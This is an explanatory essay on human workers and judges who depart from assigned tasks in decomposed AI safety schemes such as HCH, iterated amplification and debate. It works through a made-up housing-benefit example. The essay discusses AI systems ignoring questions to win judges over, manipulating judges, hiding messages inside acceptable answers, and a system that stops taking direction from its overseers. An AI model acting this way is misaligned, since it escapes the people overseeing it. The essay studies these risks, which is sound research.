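# Conscientious Deviation by Human Workers in Decomposed AI Systems

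## What is a human component, and what counts as deviating?

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building decomposed AI systems, which answer hard questions by splitting them into subtasks, assigning the subtasks to separate workers, and combining the results. The workers may be people, or models that learned to imitate people. A *human component*, or "worker" for short, is a person, or a group with its procedures, who does one assigned piece of the larger task. *Conscientious deviation* occurs when a worker departs from the assigned piece because they judge that doing it would be wrong, or that something else would do more good. An office clerk who refuses on principle to draft an eviction notice is a familiar example. In a decomposed AI system, the same act can have stranger consequences, because the worker may see very little of the larger task and a model may later learn from what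 the worker did.

### Why split a task among people

A machine learning model needs a training signal that indicates which outputs are good. A program can supply this signal for the board game Go by checking who won, and a person can supply it for photographs by labeling them correctly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither method works, which it calls "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do such a job, or take in enough of it to tell whether a machine did it well. Training on actual results, such as economic growth, is possible in principle, but each data point takes years to collect. The usual shortcut is to train on something measurable that tends to accompany success, such as how satisfied users say they are. A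 system strongly optimized for that measure may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

One way around this is to split the task. Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for a public transit system. Few people could judge well between the two sets of plans. But one person can look up what comparable projects cost to build, another can compare average waiting times, and a third can work out which groups of passengers each design would serve badly. Christiano and colleagues work through this example, dividing usefulness and cost into smaller and smaller questions, down to the interest rate on the money the city would borrow. They require only that the answers to the small questions help at all with the big one, so the split can be clumsy and wasteful.

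They also point out that combining the answers takes value judgements, for instance about which risks the city should accept. Nobody writes these values down as a formula. The system is supposed to pick them up from the people who combine the answers, so it needs those people for their values as well as their labour. The same values can lead a person to object to a piece of the work.

### HCH

The purest version of the idea is a thought experiment that the AI researcher Paul Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A woman sits at a desk with a machine that answers her questions exactly as she would have, had she been sitting at such a desk with such a machine. In effect, each question goes to a copy of her, who can put questions to further copies, who have the same help in turn. This recursion is why the acronym contains itself. Each copy thinks for a while about something small,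 and together they do far more thinking than she could in a lifetime.

Nobody can build HCH, because it requires perfect imitation and an infinitely deep tree. It is still useful as a definition, because it gives a fairly exact meaning to "what this person would conclude after thinking it through with as much help as they liked". A copy of the human sits at every point of the tree. Each copy's reply goes directly to the copy who asked, and the top copy's answer is the output. A working approximation has to replace the perfect copies with a model's predictions of the person, so it can be no more capable than that model.

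A research group, with its software, library and rulebook, could also work at the desk instead of one person. The copies would then reproduce the group's way of working, including whatever the group does when a question troubles one of its members.

### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is a training scheme that people could actually run. Christiano and colleagues write *H* for the human expert, *X* for the model in training, and Amplifyᴴ(*X*) for the human working with several copies of the model. Four processes run side by side:

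1. The system draws a question *Q*. The human writes a subquestion that would help, *X* answers it, the human reads the answer and writes another, and so on for a fixed number of rounds. Then the human writes a final answer *A*. The system stores the whole transcript, with every decision the human made.
2. A second model, *H′*, trains on these transcripts and learns to predict the human's subquestions and final answers.
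3. *H′* takes the human's place. It works through many more questions with copies of *X*, and the system records each question with the answer that the pair arrived at.
4. *X* trains on those recorded questions and answers, and so learns to produce in one go what the combined system produced in several steps. This step goes by the name of distillation.

At first *X* answers at random, so its help is worthless. But the human can answer some easy questions alone, and *X* learns to copy those answers. The human can then hand off the easy parts of slightly harder questions, and *X* learns to copy the slightly better answers that result. At each point the human with several copies of *X* does modestly better than *X* alone, so *X* always has something to learn from. If all goes well, the finished model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of *H* would have said, which is the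 link with HCH. The model doesn't have to work the way such a team would, because training discards the tree of subquestions. It may answer a question as a whole, using methods that no worker used.

In this scheme, the human divides questions and combines the answers. This work is used to train *H′*, which then generates the examples used to train *X*. No person takes part when the finished model is used. Christiano and colleagues expect few of the problems found in human organisations, because every copy of *X* is trained only to solve the problem it receives.

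Their experiments provide little evidence about real workers. They tested the scheme on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and the model learned them almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But *H* was a hand-coded program, called between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle, that split every question as its programmers intended. They acknowledge that this doesn't show whether humans can decompose interesting tasks in the real world. It also can't show whether humans would be willing to do so.

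### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the human a different role, as the judge of a debate between two AI systems. Both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and at the end the human decides which of them won. The game is zero-sum, so each system is trained to maximise its own chance of winning.

The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to know about passports or list everything that bears on the choice. The debaters have an interest in finding the considerations that matter, and they follow a single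 line of argument until it reaches a point that the judge can settle. This depends on the paper's central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which the paper presents as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

The human judges the debate at the end, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The verdict is again a training signal. After training, a user can take a system's opening answer and skip the debate. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the judge's verdicts, which could then decide most of the debates. A debate judge gives one verdict on a whole exchange, which is less work than the human does in iterated amplification, where they write the subquestions, assemble the answer, and teach the system something at each step.

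Here too, the first experiment used an image classifier as the judge instead of a human. The classifier saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and picked the honest side 88.9% of the time when two debaters, one honest and one lying, chose the pixels. The paper also describes a website built for people to argue over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, but it reports only informal play.

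### Thirty-one workers and a housing benefit

A made-up example will help keep the rest concrete. A city asks how it can cut the cost of its housing benefit. One worker receives the question and splits it among five others, who look into rents, eligibility checks, fraud, office costs and appeals. Each of the five splits their part among five more, which makes 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 workers, all different people. The 25 at the bottom answer their questions directly, the five in the middle combine the answers they get back, and the worker at the top writes the reply to the city.

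The worker with the appeals question learns that many claimants whom the city turned down win on appeal, and that each win costs the city money. So this worker writes five questions: how many appeals there were last year, how many hours of staff time one takes, what share of claimants miss the deadline, how the city's success rate compares with its neighbours', and which wording would make the appeal form harder to complete.

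That last question goes to a worker at the bottom, who sees nothing else. *Faithful execution* means doing the assigned subtask as its author meant it, whatever the worker thinks of it. Here, a faithful answer might be to refer to documents by their legal titles, put the deadline in a footnote, and phrase the questions as double negatives. The worker could finish this in ten minutes.

A worker who thinks it would be wrong to help can deviate in three ways. *Refusal* is not answering. *Reinterpretation* is answering a changed version of the task. *Redirection* is answering a different question altogether. A worker can do any of these openly, by declaring it, or covertly, by passing it off as faithful work.

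| | Open | Covert |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I will not answer this. It would keep people from money that the city owes them." | "I looked, and could not find any wording that would make the form harder." |
| Reinterpretation | "I have listed wording that makes the form clearer instead. Please do not read it as an answer to your question." | "Add a worked example to every question. The extra length will put people off." (The worker knows that the examples will help.) |
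| Redirection | "I have not worked on the wording. The city should ask why so many appeals succeed." | "Wording turns out to make little difference. What costs money is that so many appeals succeed, and the city should find out why." (The worker never looked into the wording.) |

Whether a reply is open depends on what the worker declares and has little to do with its content. For example, if a worker reinterprets a task and returns a list of clearer wording, the reinterpretation is covert unless the worker discloses it in a sentence at the top.

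The worker in the middle, who has to combine the five replies, can see the gap left by any open reply and can give the question to someone else, drop it, or stop and wonder why a colleague balked. A covert reply looks like a result, so after the covert refusal in the table, the middle worker will conclude that the city can't save money through the wording of its form and will pass that up the tree as a finding.

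Covert deviation can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Perhaps the middle worker wanted the list in order to warn the city against such wording. The city would then be told that worked examples discourage claimants, and might remove them from the form. The worker at the bottom had no way to know what the list was for.

Reinterpretation and redirection differ in degree. A reinterpreted answer still fits the slot the middle worker left for it (here, a list of wordings), while a redirected answer needs a different slot. Much ordinary interpretation is not deviation at all. A worker who has to guess whether "the form" includes the online version, and guesses sensibly, is doing what the question's author would want.

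A debate judge can also deviate, though with fewer options. Suppose one system recommends the harder form and accurately states how much it would save, while the other recommends getting more decisions right the first time, which would save less. The first should win under the judge's instructions, but the judge picks the second because they dislike the harder form. Since a verdict only names a winner, this deviation will be covert unless the designers have left room for the judge to explain.

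### Conscience and its lookalikes

Much of what goes wrong with human work has nothing to do with conscience, but it can look identical to conscientious deviation. For example, workers could send the reply "I could not find any wording that would make the form harder" for several different reasons. An honest worker may have searched properly and come to a mistaken conclusion. A careless one may have glanced at the form and given up. A self-interested worker on piece rates may have picked the quickest reply that would pass. A saboteur, who has a grudge against the city or takes money from someone who does, may want the report to be bad, whatever its subject. A conscientious worker may have thought of four such wordings immediately and decided to withhold them.

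These people differ only in their reasons, so we can tell them apart by asking what each would do if circumstances changed. Someone who has made an honest mistake will correct it when a colleague points it out. Closer supervision or better pay would prevent much of the carelessness and self-interest. The conscientious worker would send the same reply after a second reading and at double the pay. But if the task had been to count last year's appeals, the conscientious worker would have counted them accurately, while the saboteur would have spoiled that count too.

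Calling a deviation conscientious describes why the worker departed from the task and leaves open whether they should have. The worker may have misunderstood what the question was for, or may hold moral views that most people would reject.

A worker may also have mixed motives. Suppose the worker's brother has an appeal pending with this city. The worker believes that a confusing form would be an injustice to thousands of claimants, and also knows that it might cost the family several months' rent. It seems best to count the refusal as conscientious deviation if the worker would have refused on moral grounds alone. An outsider cannot check this, and the worker may not be sure either, so a system that has only the worker's reply will often be unable to classify the case.

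People disagree about whether capable, well-meaning workers would carry out the pieces of work they receive, or would deviate often enough, and for similar enough reasons, to change what the whole system produces. They also disagree about what designers should want. When one worker in 31 objects to the question about the appeal form, designers could want the city's answer to come out as if nobody had objected, or they could want the objection to change the answer or stop it.

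## Why do amplification schemes assume that the human does the assigned task?

When designers split a task because nobody can judge it as a whole, they cannot check the finished answer directly. They can still check the workers, so most arguments for the safety of these schemes start with the workers. The *faithful-human assumption* is that human workers do their subtasks as assigned, apart from rare or random failures.

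### What counts as a rare or random failure

The assumption that workers do the assigned task allows them to be slow, ignorant or mistaken, and even to act in bad faith occasionally. For example, designers can tolerate a careful person who feels an irresistible urge to wreck the project on one day in a million, because the urge is rare and its timing is unrelated to the question the person is given or to what the other workers are doing.

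Even if each worker rarely deviates, a large tree is likely to contain some who do. In the tree of 31 workers, if each one deviates with probability 1 in 1,000, independently of the others, the chance that at least one deviates is 1 − 0.999³¹, or about 3%. A tree that splits every question in five and has ten levels below the top has 12,207,031 workers. Even at one in a million, about 12 of them will deviate, on average, each time the system runs. Designers therefore hope to put the same question to several workers and compare their replies, which helps only if the workers' failures don't coincide.

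Conscientious deviation doesn't fit the exception, because it depends on the question. A worker who won't make the appeal form harder will refuse every time, and so will most people with a similar conscience. If one question in 10,000 troubles this worker, they deviate on only 0.01% of questions overall, but every run that needs the troubling question will contain a deviation.

### From cooperative workers to a cooperative system

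Researchers who study iterated amplification often ask separately whether HCH itself would be safe and whether a trained model would come close enough to HCH to share that safety. The faithful-human assumption matters mainly for the first question.

We can picture HCH as many copies of one well-meaning person, each honestly trying to help the group reach its goal and to notice and fix mistakes. AI safety researchers call someone with this attitude *corrigible*, meaning honest and cooperative towards the person served and open to correction by them. The copies at the bottom answer small questions honestly. A copy one level up combines those answers honestly, so its own answer is honest too. This repeats at each level up to the top copy, whose answer the user reads.

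In iterated amplification, the step also repeats over time. If the human and several copies of the model cooperate with the user, and the next model learns to imitate them, the human has cooperative helpers in the next round. Both versions of the argument need a faithful human at every step. If the human covertly refuses even once, the copy above will combine a false answer with true ones, even though that copy is still cooperating.

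A group of agents may act against its operator's intentions even if each agent faithfully does its assigned task. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his research programme, gives the example of an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. Some agents propose increasing the number of views. Others pursue that subgoal very competently, without understanding its purpose, and count every view three times. No agent deviates from its assigned task. Zhu lists how to make a group of aligned agents more capable without introducing misaligned behaviour as an open question in Christiano's programme.

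Harmless-looking questions can cause worse problems than a bad statistic. Suppose a worker in the housing benefit tree asks what the city wants and gets a good description, which lists lower costs and fair treatment of claimants. The worker then asks what action would be best by those standards. Someone does an honest analysis and recommends settling every pending appeal tonight, before the council can meet and object. If the system acts on this, it is no longer corrigible, even though each worker was, because it is pursuing a set of values and has stopped taking direction from the council.

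To prevent innocent steps from combining to cause trouble, workers would need to know which combinations do so, and good intentions don't supply that knowledge. So designers have a reason to want workers who follow a tested procedure. The more closely workers follow it, the less they rely on their own judgement.

### Three pictures of the worker

AI safety researchers have pictured the human in HCH in at least three ways, which differ in how much of the worker's judgement survives.

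One is a worker whom the designers hire through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The worker reads a question of reasonable length, thinks briefly, and either answers it or writes subquestions for other hired workers. Safety comes from the worker, who means well, understands words such as "harm" and "fair" much as other people do, and writes in plain language that an observer can monitor. This picture leaves the most room for conscience, because a worker who gets the appeal-form question has no rule to consult and has to decide alone what to do with it. The worker may refuse out of the same decency that makes the designers trust them.

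It isn't clear that this kind of safety would last as the system grew. Well-meaning people who each think for a few minutes could still hand control to an unsafe computer process, either by accident or because they thought it was a good idea.

In another picture of HCH, a lookup table replaces the human worker. A team of AI safety researchers writes down 100 million questions that they believe cover all human reasoning. For each question, they write the subquestions to ask and a short program that combines the answers. (At ten minutes per question, this would take about 8,300 working years of 2,000 hours each.) Safety comes from the team's knowledge of AI safety, proofs about the table's properties, and tests of the whole system. Nobody is there to object when a question arrives, so the team must have put any conscience the system has into the table in advance. They might have entered a refusal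 next to the appeal-form question.

In the third picture, the same team writes a manual on how to split and answer questions, and hires someone to apply it. The worker studies the manual carefully, and the team monitors the work. The team has experimented with many similar people, so they know roughly what such a worker will produce. The worker replaces a table too large to write down. For example, a trained translator can translate any ten-word English sentence into German on request, though nobody could list all the translations.

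As with the table, safety comes from the team's preparations. The worker still has a conscience, but the team makes use of it only in cases they foresaw. If the manual has a rule against helping anyone hide people's legal rights, a worker who refuses the appeal-form question is doing the assigned task faithfully. Without that rule, the same refusal is a deviation, and the monitors would presumably try to train the worker out of it.

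Critics object that the table and the manual give up what made HCH attractive. The hope was that a system could learn to reason in ways people endorse, so researchers wouldn't have to notice and solve every critical problem of reasoning before they built it. A team that writes a table has to notice and solve those problems in advance, and so does a team that writes a manual, to the extent that the worker only reproduces the table from it.

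Defenders concede part of this. A team with a table needs some way to find and correct all its mistakes, which could take a great deal of work. But a worker with a manual can cope with things its authors missed. If a question contains a typing error, the worker recognizes the intended question and answers it. The team could add misspelled versions of each question to the table, or a thousand sanity-check questions, but it would have to think of these first. Defenders also admit that a worker who sees only a small piece of text can't notice very much.

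The typing error example leaves more room for conscience than its defenders may have intended. To correct a typing error, a worker must read the question for its purpose, and will sometimes notice that the purpose is bad. It is hard to see how a team could keep workers' ability to correct errors while removing their ability to notice bad purposes. The team could tell workers to ignore what they notice, but that depends on the workers' willingness to obey, which is the point in doubt.

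### A corrigible assistant in the box

According to Zhu, readers often misunderstand HCH because they imagine people in the boxes, when they should imagine a corrigible AI assistant. This assistant is something like a question-answering program that has learned from all of Wikipedia and can use that knowledge to answer new questions about the physical world or social situations. Its trainers start with a version they have deliberately limited, for example by restricting how long it can reflect on a question, so that it can't do anything dangerous without their recognising the danger. They then combine copies of it to bootstrap stronger systems.

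The trainers reward the assistant for actions that people approve of, much as if someone rated each action from 1 to 5 after seeing it. They also question the assistant about its reasons and penalise it heavily if the reasons look subversive. Zhu compares the trainers to a boss who grills an employee about a report.

Corrigibility here involves a good deal of caution. If a user delegates a job to a well-meaning assistant, who delegates it to another, and so on for 100 layers, the last assistant may work towards a badly distorted version of what the user cares about. So the trainers want an assistant that doubts whether it has understood and checks with its overseer when unsure what the overseer would approve of.

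Designers have to assume that a human worker will do the assigned task faithfully, whereas they have to train an AI assistant to do it and can test whether the training worked. An assistant has no family with a stake in the outcome and no wages to lose. It may have picked up some scruples from human writing, but its trainers can try to change these in ways that they couldn't change a colleague's.

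Given the appeal-form question, a person might refuse to answer because tricking claimants is wrong. A corrigible assistant would instead ask whether the overseer wants wording to use or wording to avoid, which would have prevented the mistake in which the city removed helpful examples from its form. But once the overseer replied that the city does want a harder form, the assistant's doubt would be settled, because it was being cautious about the overseer's wishes rather than about the claimants.

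People still rate the assistant's actions and judge its explanations, so designers now need them to do that job faithfully. A rater who dislikes the harder form could conscientiously deviate by giving a poor rating to an accurate list of confusing wordings.

The approach also depends on whether trainers can instil corrigibility. Zhu reports Christiano's intuitions that corrigibility has a simple core which people could impart to a powerful system, and that a somewhat corrigible system will want to become more corrigible. Christiano grants that either intuition could be wrong, in which case he would be much more pessimistic about the whole programme. The assistant in the box also doesn't describe every version of the scheme, since Christiano and colleagues train a model on the human expert's own choices.

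### Why copies of one person might get along

Anyone who has worked in a large organisation may doubt that a group of decent people will behave well as a whole. Most officials in a slow, unhelpful bureaucracy are sincerely trying to help. HCH looks rather like an infinite bureaucracy, so it is reasonable to ask why it would do better.

The main reply is that members of a real organisation have different interests and values, even when most of them consciously try to help. Economists attribute a good deal of waste to these differences. Employees exaggerate their contributions, suppliers hide their true costs, and everyone pays for contracts and supervisors to guard against everyone else. In economists' models, most of this waste would disappear if everyone had the same goals. Copies of one person have the same goals, and none of them gains by taking credit from another. The copies also cost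 nothing in the thought experiment, so HCH could use any number of them for checking and coordination, whereas a real firm has to limit its spending on both.

Sceptics answer that people with identical goals can still lack information. Even in a small company where everybody wants the product to succeed, people will misunderstand instructions, repeat work and fail to identify which part went wrong. Extra copies may help with some of this, but each has to understand what the others are doing, and explaining half-finished work takes time.

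Deviation can also let persuasive messages spread through the tree, whether or not they are true. Suppose that a copy far down the tree ignores its question and replies, "Whoever asked the original question urgently needs to know this", followed by a stirring argument. The copy above finds the argument compelling and passes it on. In a huge tree, many copies will write such messages, and the most persuasive ones will reach the top. Every copy may have meant well, since a conscientious worker might send this kind of open redirection.

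Shared values do remove one cause of conscientious deviation. A copy who receives the appeal-form question knows that another copy of herself wrote it. Since she wouldn't want to trick claimants, she can infer the list is probably for a warning and answer with a clear conscience. A stranger among the 31 workers can't make that inference.

The original question comes from a user, whose values the copies may not share. Agreement among the copies doesn't help with a conflict between all of them and the user. It may make the conflict worse, because if one copy concludes that the user's project is wrong, the others are likely to agree when they see the same evidence. Some people would also decline to take part if they found themselves working in an endless tree of their own copies, and a tree made of such a person would produce very little.

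Christiano and colleagues rely on training each copy of the model only to solve its assigned problem. They can't rely on this for the human expert, who wasn't trained from scratch for that purpose.

### The judge as the standard of correctness

In the mathematical theory of debate, the human's reliability is part of the definition of a right answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts a legal contract. Every passage has to be right, because a misplaced comma can cost millions, but having experts read a whole contract for each training example would be far too expensive. There is also no formula for a correct contract. Instead, "correctness is defined by human judgement".

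Computer scientists know that a weak checker can verify the claims of a much more powerful system. But their main theorems apply to tasks with exact mathematical definitions, and don't hold when a computation depends on a black box such as a person's opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by making two systems compete.

They model human judgement as an oracle, 𝒪, which takes a question *z* and returns 0 or 1. A set of written instructions, *M*, can consult the oracle repeatedly while working on a problem *x*. The right answer to *x* is "yes" exactly when *M*, given the oracle's replies, ends with 1. Two debaters, *A* and *B*, argue about whether it does. A verifier then decides, after putting a small number of questions to the oracle. The debate works if it meets two conditions, for some numbers *c* > ½ > *s*:

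- If the right answer is "yes", and *A* is honest, the verifier accepts with probability at least *c*, whatever *B* does.
- If the right answer is "no", and *B* is honest, the verifier accepts with probability at most *s*, whatever *A* does.

They prove that for a wide class of problems, the number of questions put to the oracle can stay constant however long the computation is. A human rater could then read the same small number of sentences from a contract of any length.

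Suppose one of those questions is whether a confusing form would save the city money. The judge thinks it would, but answers "no" because they don't want the city to use it. In the theory, the oracle has returned 0, so 0 is the correct reply. The proof still holds, and an honest debater is now one who argues in line with the judge's scruple. The theory can't describe this as a deviation, because it defines the correct reply as whatever the judge replies.

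The theory excludes some judges. In its simpler version, the oracle always gives the same reply to the same question. In the version that allows for uncertain human judgement, each reply is an independent random draw. A judge who works out which debater a reply would benefit and answers accordingly may break these conditions, as may one who tries to make up for an earlier verdict. Because the verifier asks so few questions, a single reply can decide the debate.

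Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that formal analyses of debate, and of more recent protocols with only one AI system, treat human judgements as defining what is correct. In their own model, a claim is true or false whatever the human thinks, and the human checks it over several rounds and may make mistakes. For instance, a conference organiser might check an AI system's claim that a schedule has no conflicts by testing one of the schedule's *J* requirements, chosen at random. If there is a conflict, a correctly done check will find it with probability at least 1/*J*.

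They limit the chance of ever accepting a false claim to a level the user chooses. If the review has enough rounds, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product of the chances that each round goes right. For example, if each of ten rounds has a 0.95 chance that the AI system responds adequately and the human checks correctly, this minimum is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

A judge can be wrong in this model, so a conscientious deviation would at least count as an error. But Zhang and colleagues need to know in advance how often the human errs. They model the human's reliability in terms of effort, mental load and expertise, and limit the number of rounds to allow for fatigue. These factors cause honest mistakes. A judge who deliberately fails every check that would support the harder appeal form has an error rate of 100% on those claims, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a true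 one falls to zero.

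## Would a well-meaning person answer the question asked?

The worker in the housing benefit example deviated because the question about the appeal form was objectionable. But a person may also abandon an innocent question because they think they can do more good with something else. Joe Collman, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* (2021) that this would usually happen in debate if the debaters were good enough. His argument covers any debate in which the AI systems write their answers freely and a human picks the winner.

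Collman is more than 99% confident that perfect debaters would cause this problem with a judge who cares about consequences. He is less sure about what would happen in practice, and is about 70% confident that he hasn't missed a trivial fix and that the problem is too serious to ignore.

### What is 2 + 2?

The argument has five premises:

1. The judge is a consequentialist, meaning someone who judges acts by their results. Whatever the instructions say, such a judge is really deciding which verdict would be best for the world.
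2. Once enough is at stake, the judge will act on that and set the instructions aside.
3. With very able debaters a great deal is always at stake, because they could tell the judge something enormously valuable.
4. The most valuable thing they could say will rarely have anything to do with the question.
5. The verdict affects what the systems learn to say in future, so the judge has a reason to vote for the valuable reply as well as to read it.

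Suppose a judge is instructed to pick the reply that best answers the question "What is 2 + 2?" One system, Alice, replies "4". The other, Bob, ignores the sum and describes something people could do immediately to reduce the risk of human extinction, arguing convincingly that rewarding this reply would be best for the world by the judge's own values. Collman thinks a judge who cares about results would probably choose Bob, despite knowing that Alice gave the better answer.

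Collman argues that debate could work exactly as its designers hoped, with the judge only ever coming to believe true things, and people would still not get answers to their questions. The judge can believe that one reply is the better answer and still decide that another should win.

Collman argues that Bob wouldn't just say "4, and by the way..." because answers have a maximum length, and a perfect debater would use all of it for whatever does the most good. This isn't very convincing for a sum, since the digit takes up one character, and if two debaters offered equally good plans, most judges would surely prefer the one that started with "4". But most questions worth putting to such a system need long answers. A debater with a thousand characters has to choose between useful advice on a city's housing benefit and a plan to prevent the next pandemic.

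Collman expects the change to be gradual. The systems would first clarify the question, then adjust it, generalise it, and append extra material to their answers, and only later ignore it. He thinks the trouble starts when a system is better than its users at working out what they should ask next. The judge deviates when *v* − *a* > *c*, where *v* is the good the judge expects from rewarding the valuable reply, *a* is the good expected from rewarding the direct answer, and *c* is the harm expected from breaking the rules. When the question is a sum, *a* is close to zero, and *v* grows as the debaters improve. Collman has an intuition, which he admits is vague, that *v* could exceed *c* quite soon after a general question-answering system becomes useful, though this depends a lot on the judge.

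From then on, people would find the system hard to steer. They could no longer train it on a new topic by asking about that topic, because the reply would depend on the state of the world and hardly at all on the question. Designers could also no longer rely on asking only questions on which they trust honest answers to win, because the debaters could talk about anything. A dishonest debater could look for whatever subject the judge is most gullible about, which might well be a radical plan to save the world.

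### Paris or 42

Discussions of HCH include a starker example. A person is asked "What is the capital of France?" and knows that writing "42" will save the world, while writing anything else will doom it. Any decent person would write "42", and so would HCH, since it consists of copies of that person.

This person fails at the task because their values are good. *Task alignment* means doing the assigned task in the best-intentioned way possible, so a task-aligned worker would write "Paris". Alignment in the broader sense means doing whatever one's values recommend, which here is writing "42". The two usually lead to the same action, because well-meaning people mostly want to do the job in front of them, but they differ when a well-meaning person would rather not do it. With the appeal form, a task-aligned worker might list the confusing wordings and add a warning about the claimants who would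 lose out, while a worker who followed their values might send nothing.

HCH is a question-answering system only if the worker's task is to answer the question. If we instead describe the task as writing the best possible response to a piece of text, "42" is a faithful response, but nobody can rely on HCH to answer questions.

Choosing the person carefully doesn't solve this either. Someone who has never misled an employer might do so, without any change in their values, if they had a trillion dollars to spend and a catastrophe to prevent. HCH gives a person far more resources than they have in ordinary life, so their everyday behaviour is a limited guide to what HCH would do.

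Some researchers reply that they don't need a system with such broad ambitions. They want a meek research assistant that works on whatever they ask, even when they ask the wrong thing, and helps them design something better. A task-aligned system would be enough for this. However, the usual argument for the safety of HCH is that it does what a decent person would do. Designers who want "Paris" where a decent person would write "42" need a different argument for those cases. They could reject every output that doesn't answer the question, but the person would still want to get the message out and could hide it in an acceptable answer, for example by describing Paris in exactly 42 words.

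A question about the capital of France will never give a well-meaning worker a reason to deviate, but the questions AI researchers would most like to ask might. Suppose they ask for the last missing step in building a very powerful AI system. The answer will change the world, whether the building then takes two minutes or two years, so a worker who realises this has a strong reason to consider delaying or slanting the answer. The same worker may have had no reason to deviate on the thousand smaller questions that came before, so a long record of faithful answers would be weak evidence that the worker will answer this one faithfully.

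Some researchers now aim for something close to task alignment in AI systems. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), describes the goal as systems that follow our instructions in safe ways and, if possible, have no long-term aims beyond what this requires. He thinks the most important motives are those that lead a system to reject opportunities to go rogue, and that this leaves much more room for error in its other motives. Human workers fit this description less easily because they bring long-term aims that no designer chose.

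### Using a reply without voting for it

Readers of Collman's post objected that a judge who has read Bob's plan can mark "4" as correct and still use the plan to save the world. Collman agrees, so his argument needs the premise about training, because the vote affects only what the systems learn to say next.

Collman compares this to a burning building. The question writers, the judge and the debaters are all inside, and most of them haven't noticed the fire. The question is what time to have lunch. One debater convinces the judge that there is a fire, and the other says that one o'clock would be best. According to Collman, it takes no exotic reasoning to vote for the fire warning. The judge wants to hear about the next fire too, so he wants to encourage debaters who mention fires. Collman doubts that many people would vote for one o'clock, and wouldn't want the values of anyone who did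 to have much influence over an AI system.

The example is persuasive partly because we would all want the judge to make an exception for a fire. Designers could write that exception into the instructions, and a judge who voted for the warning would then be doing the assigned task. But someone would still have to decide what counts as an emergency, and debaters who win by persuading the judge have an incentive to argue that almost everything does.

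If the vote matters only because of training, the problem should go away once training stops. Collman expects very able debaters to go back to answering questions then, provided they know training is over and had no other persuasive argument for ignoring the question. One reader thought they would more likely keep the habit they had learned.

Another objection is that the judge has no reason to hurry. If the debaters know something valuable, people can ask about it next week, after thinking carefully about how to ask. Collman replies that delay loses stars. By his very rough estimate, the expansion of the universe puts about two stars out of our reach every second, or about 1.2 million in a week. He guesses that each second of delay in reducing the risk of extinction loses far more, perhaps ten million stars on average. Many people don't value distant stars and the lives that might exist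 around them in this way, and they won't be persuaded by these figures. Collman would say this doesn't matter much, because his argument needs only some consideration that persuades the judge, and a very able debater would be good at finding one.

One reader argued that rewarding non-answers is a problem only if the judges are irrational or the debaters have manipulated them. A rational judge can work out whether rewarding non-answers does harm overall and refuse to do it if so, and if it does no harm, there is no problem.

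Collman replied that he had never assumed that judges are perfectly rational. He expects all humans and groups of humans to have weaknesses that perfect debaters would exploit. A judge might also believe that non-answers are generally bad but become convinced, perhaps correctly, that a particular one is an exception. Promises don't help much, because a judge who has promised to follow the rules can still be persuaded later to break them.

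The dilemma still weakens the argument somewhat. A system that reliably answers what people ask becomes more valuable as it becomes more capable, so the harm from spoiling it, *c*, grows along with *v*. The five premises don't establish which grows faster. Collman thinks concern for training could plausibly persuade a judge to follow the rules, but he expects this to work only when the non-answer isn't much more valuable than the direct answer. Debaters could also argue around that concern. If the question is trivial, Bob can argue that the systems need practice only on important questions. If the judge cares most about keeping debate safe, Bob can ignore the sum and propose a safer way to run debates.

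Collman also considers a judge who votes for the direct answer with some probability *p* and otherwise for the valuable non-answer. This probably would not produce a mixture of the two. If *p* were the same for every question, debaters who play to win would always answer directly when *p* was above one half and never when it was below. The judge would have to vary *p* with the importance of the question, and the debaters could then argue about how important it is.

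### Ignoring the question stops being a warning sign

Collman's most important reply to the dilemma concerns the harmless case, where the judge is right to reward a non-answer. Today, if a question-answering system ignored an arithmetic question and started talking about saving the world, its developers would suspect a fault. They couldn't suspect one as readily if good systems sometimes did the same.

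Some invented figures show how much evidence they could lose. Suppose 1 system in 100 has a dangerous fault, faulty systems ignore half of their questions, and sound ones ignore 1 in 1,000. When a system ignores a question, the probability that it is faulty rises from 1% to about 83%. Now suppose sound systems ignore a quarter of their questions because judges have rightly rewarded them for it. An ignored question then raises the probability to only about 2%.

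Rewarding non-answers also makes the judges' behaviour harder to interpret. One judge may vote for a non-answer because it is best for the world, and another because a debater has manipulated them. Both would tell an investigator that they heard a very convincing argument. Correct decisions to reward non-answers therefore make incorrect ones harder to detect, which is a drawback even if every exception is justified.

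Developers might find it difficult to tell good non-answers from bad ones by examining their content. One reader doubted that perfect debaters would produce a working plan, and thought they would more likely produce something like a detailed design for a perpetual motion machine, with a division by zero hidden in the proof. Collman replied that debate can fail in many ways, and that he was describing what happens even if it works. But his account of the later stages of a debate still suggests that checking would be difficult. Once debaters can win by offering valuable information, they will spend less of their limited space justifying it, because at some point another important claim is worth more to the judge than further support for the last one. A transcript might then consist of many exciting claims with just enough evidence for each. If one of them is that a certain experiment is cheap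 and safe, the debaters may have no incentive to check that it is safe.

### Could designers hold the judge to the question?

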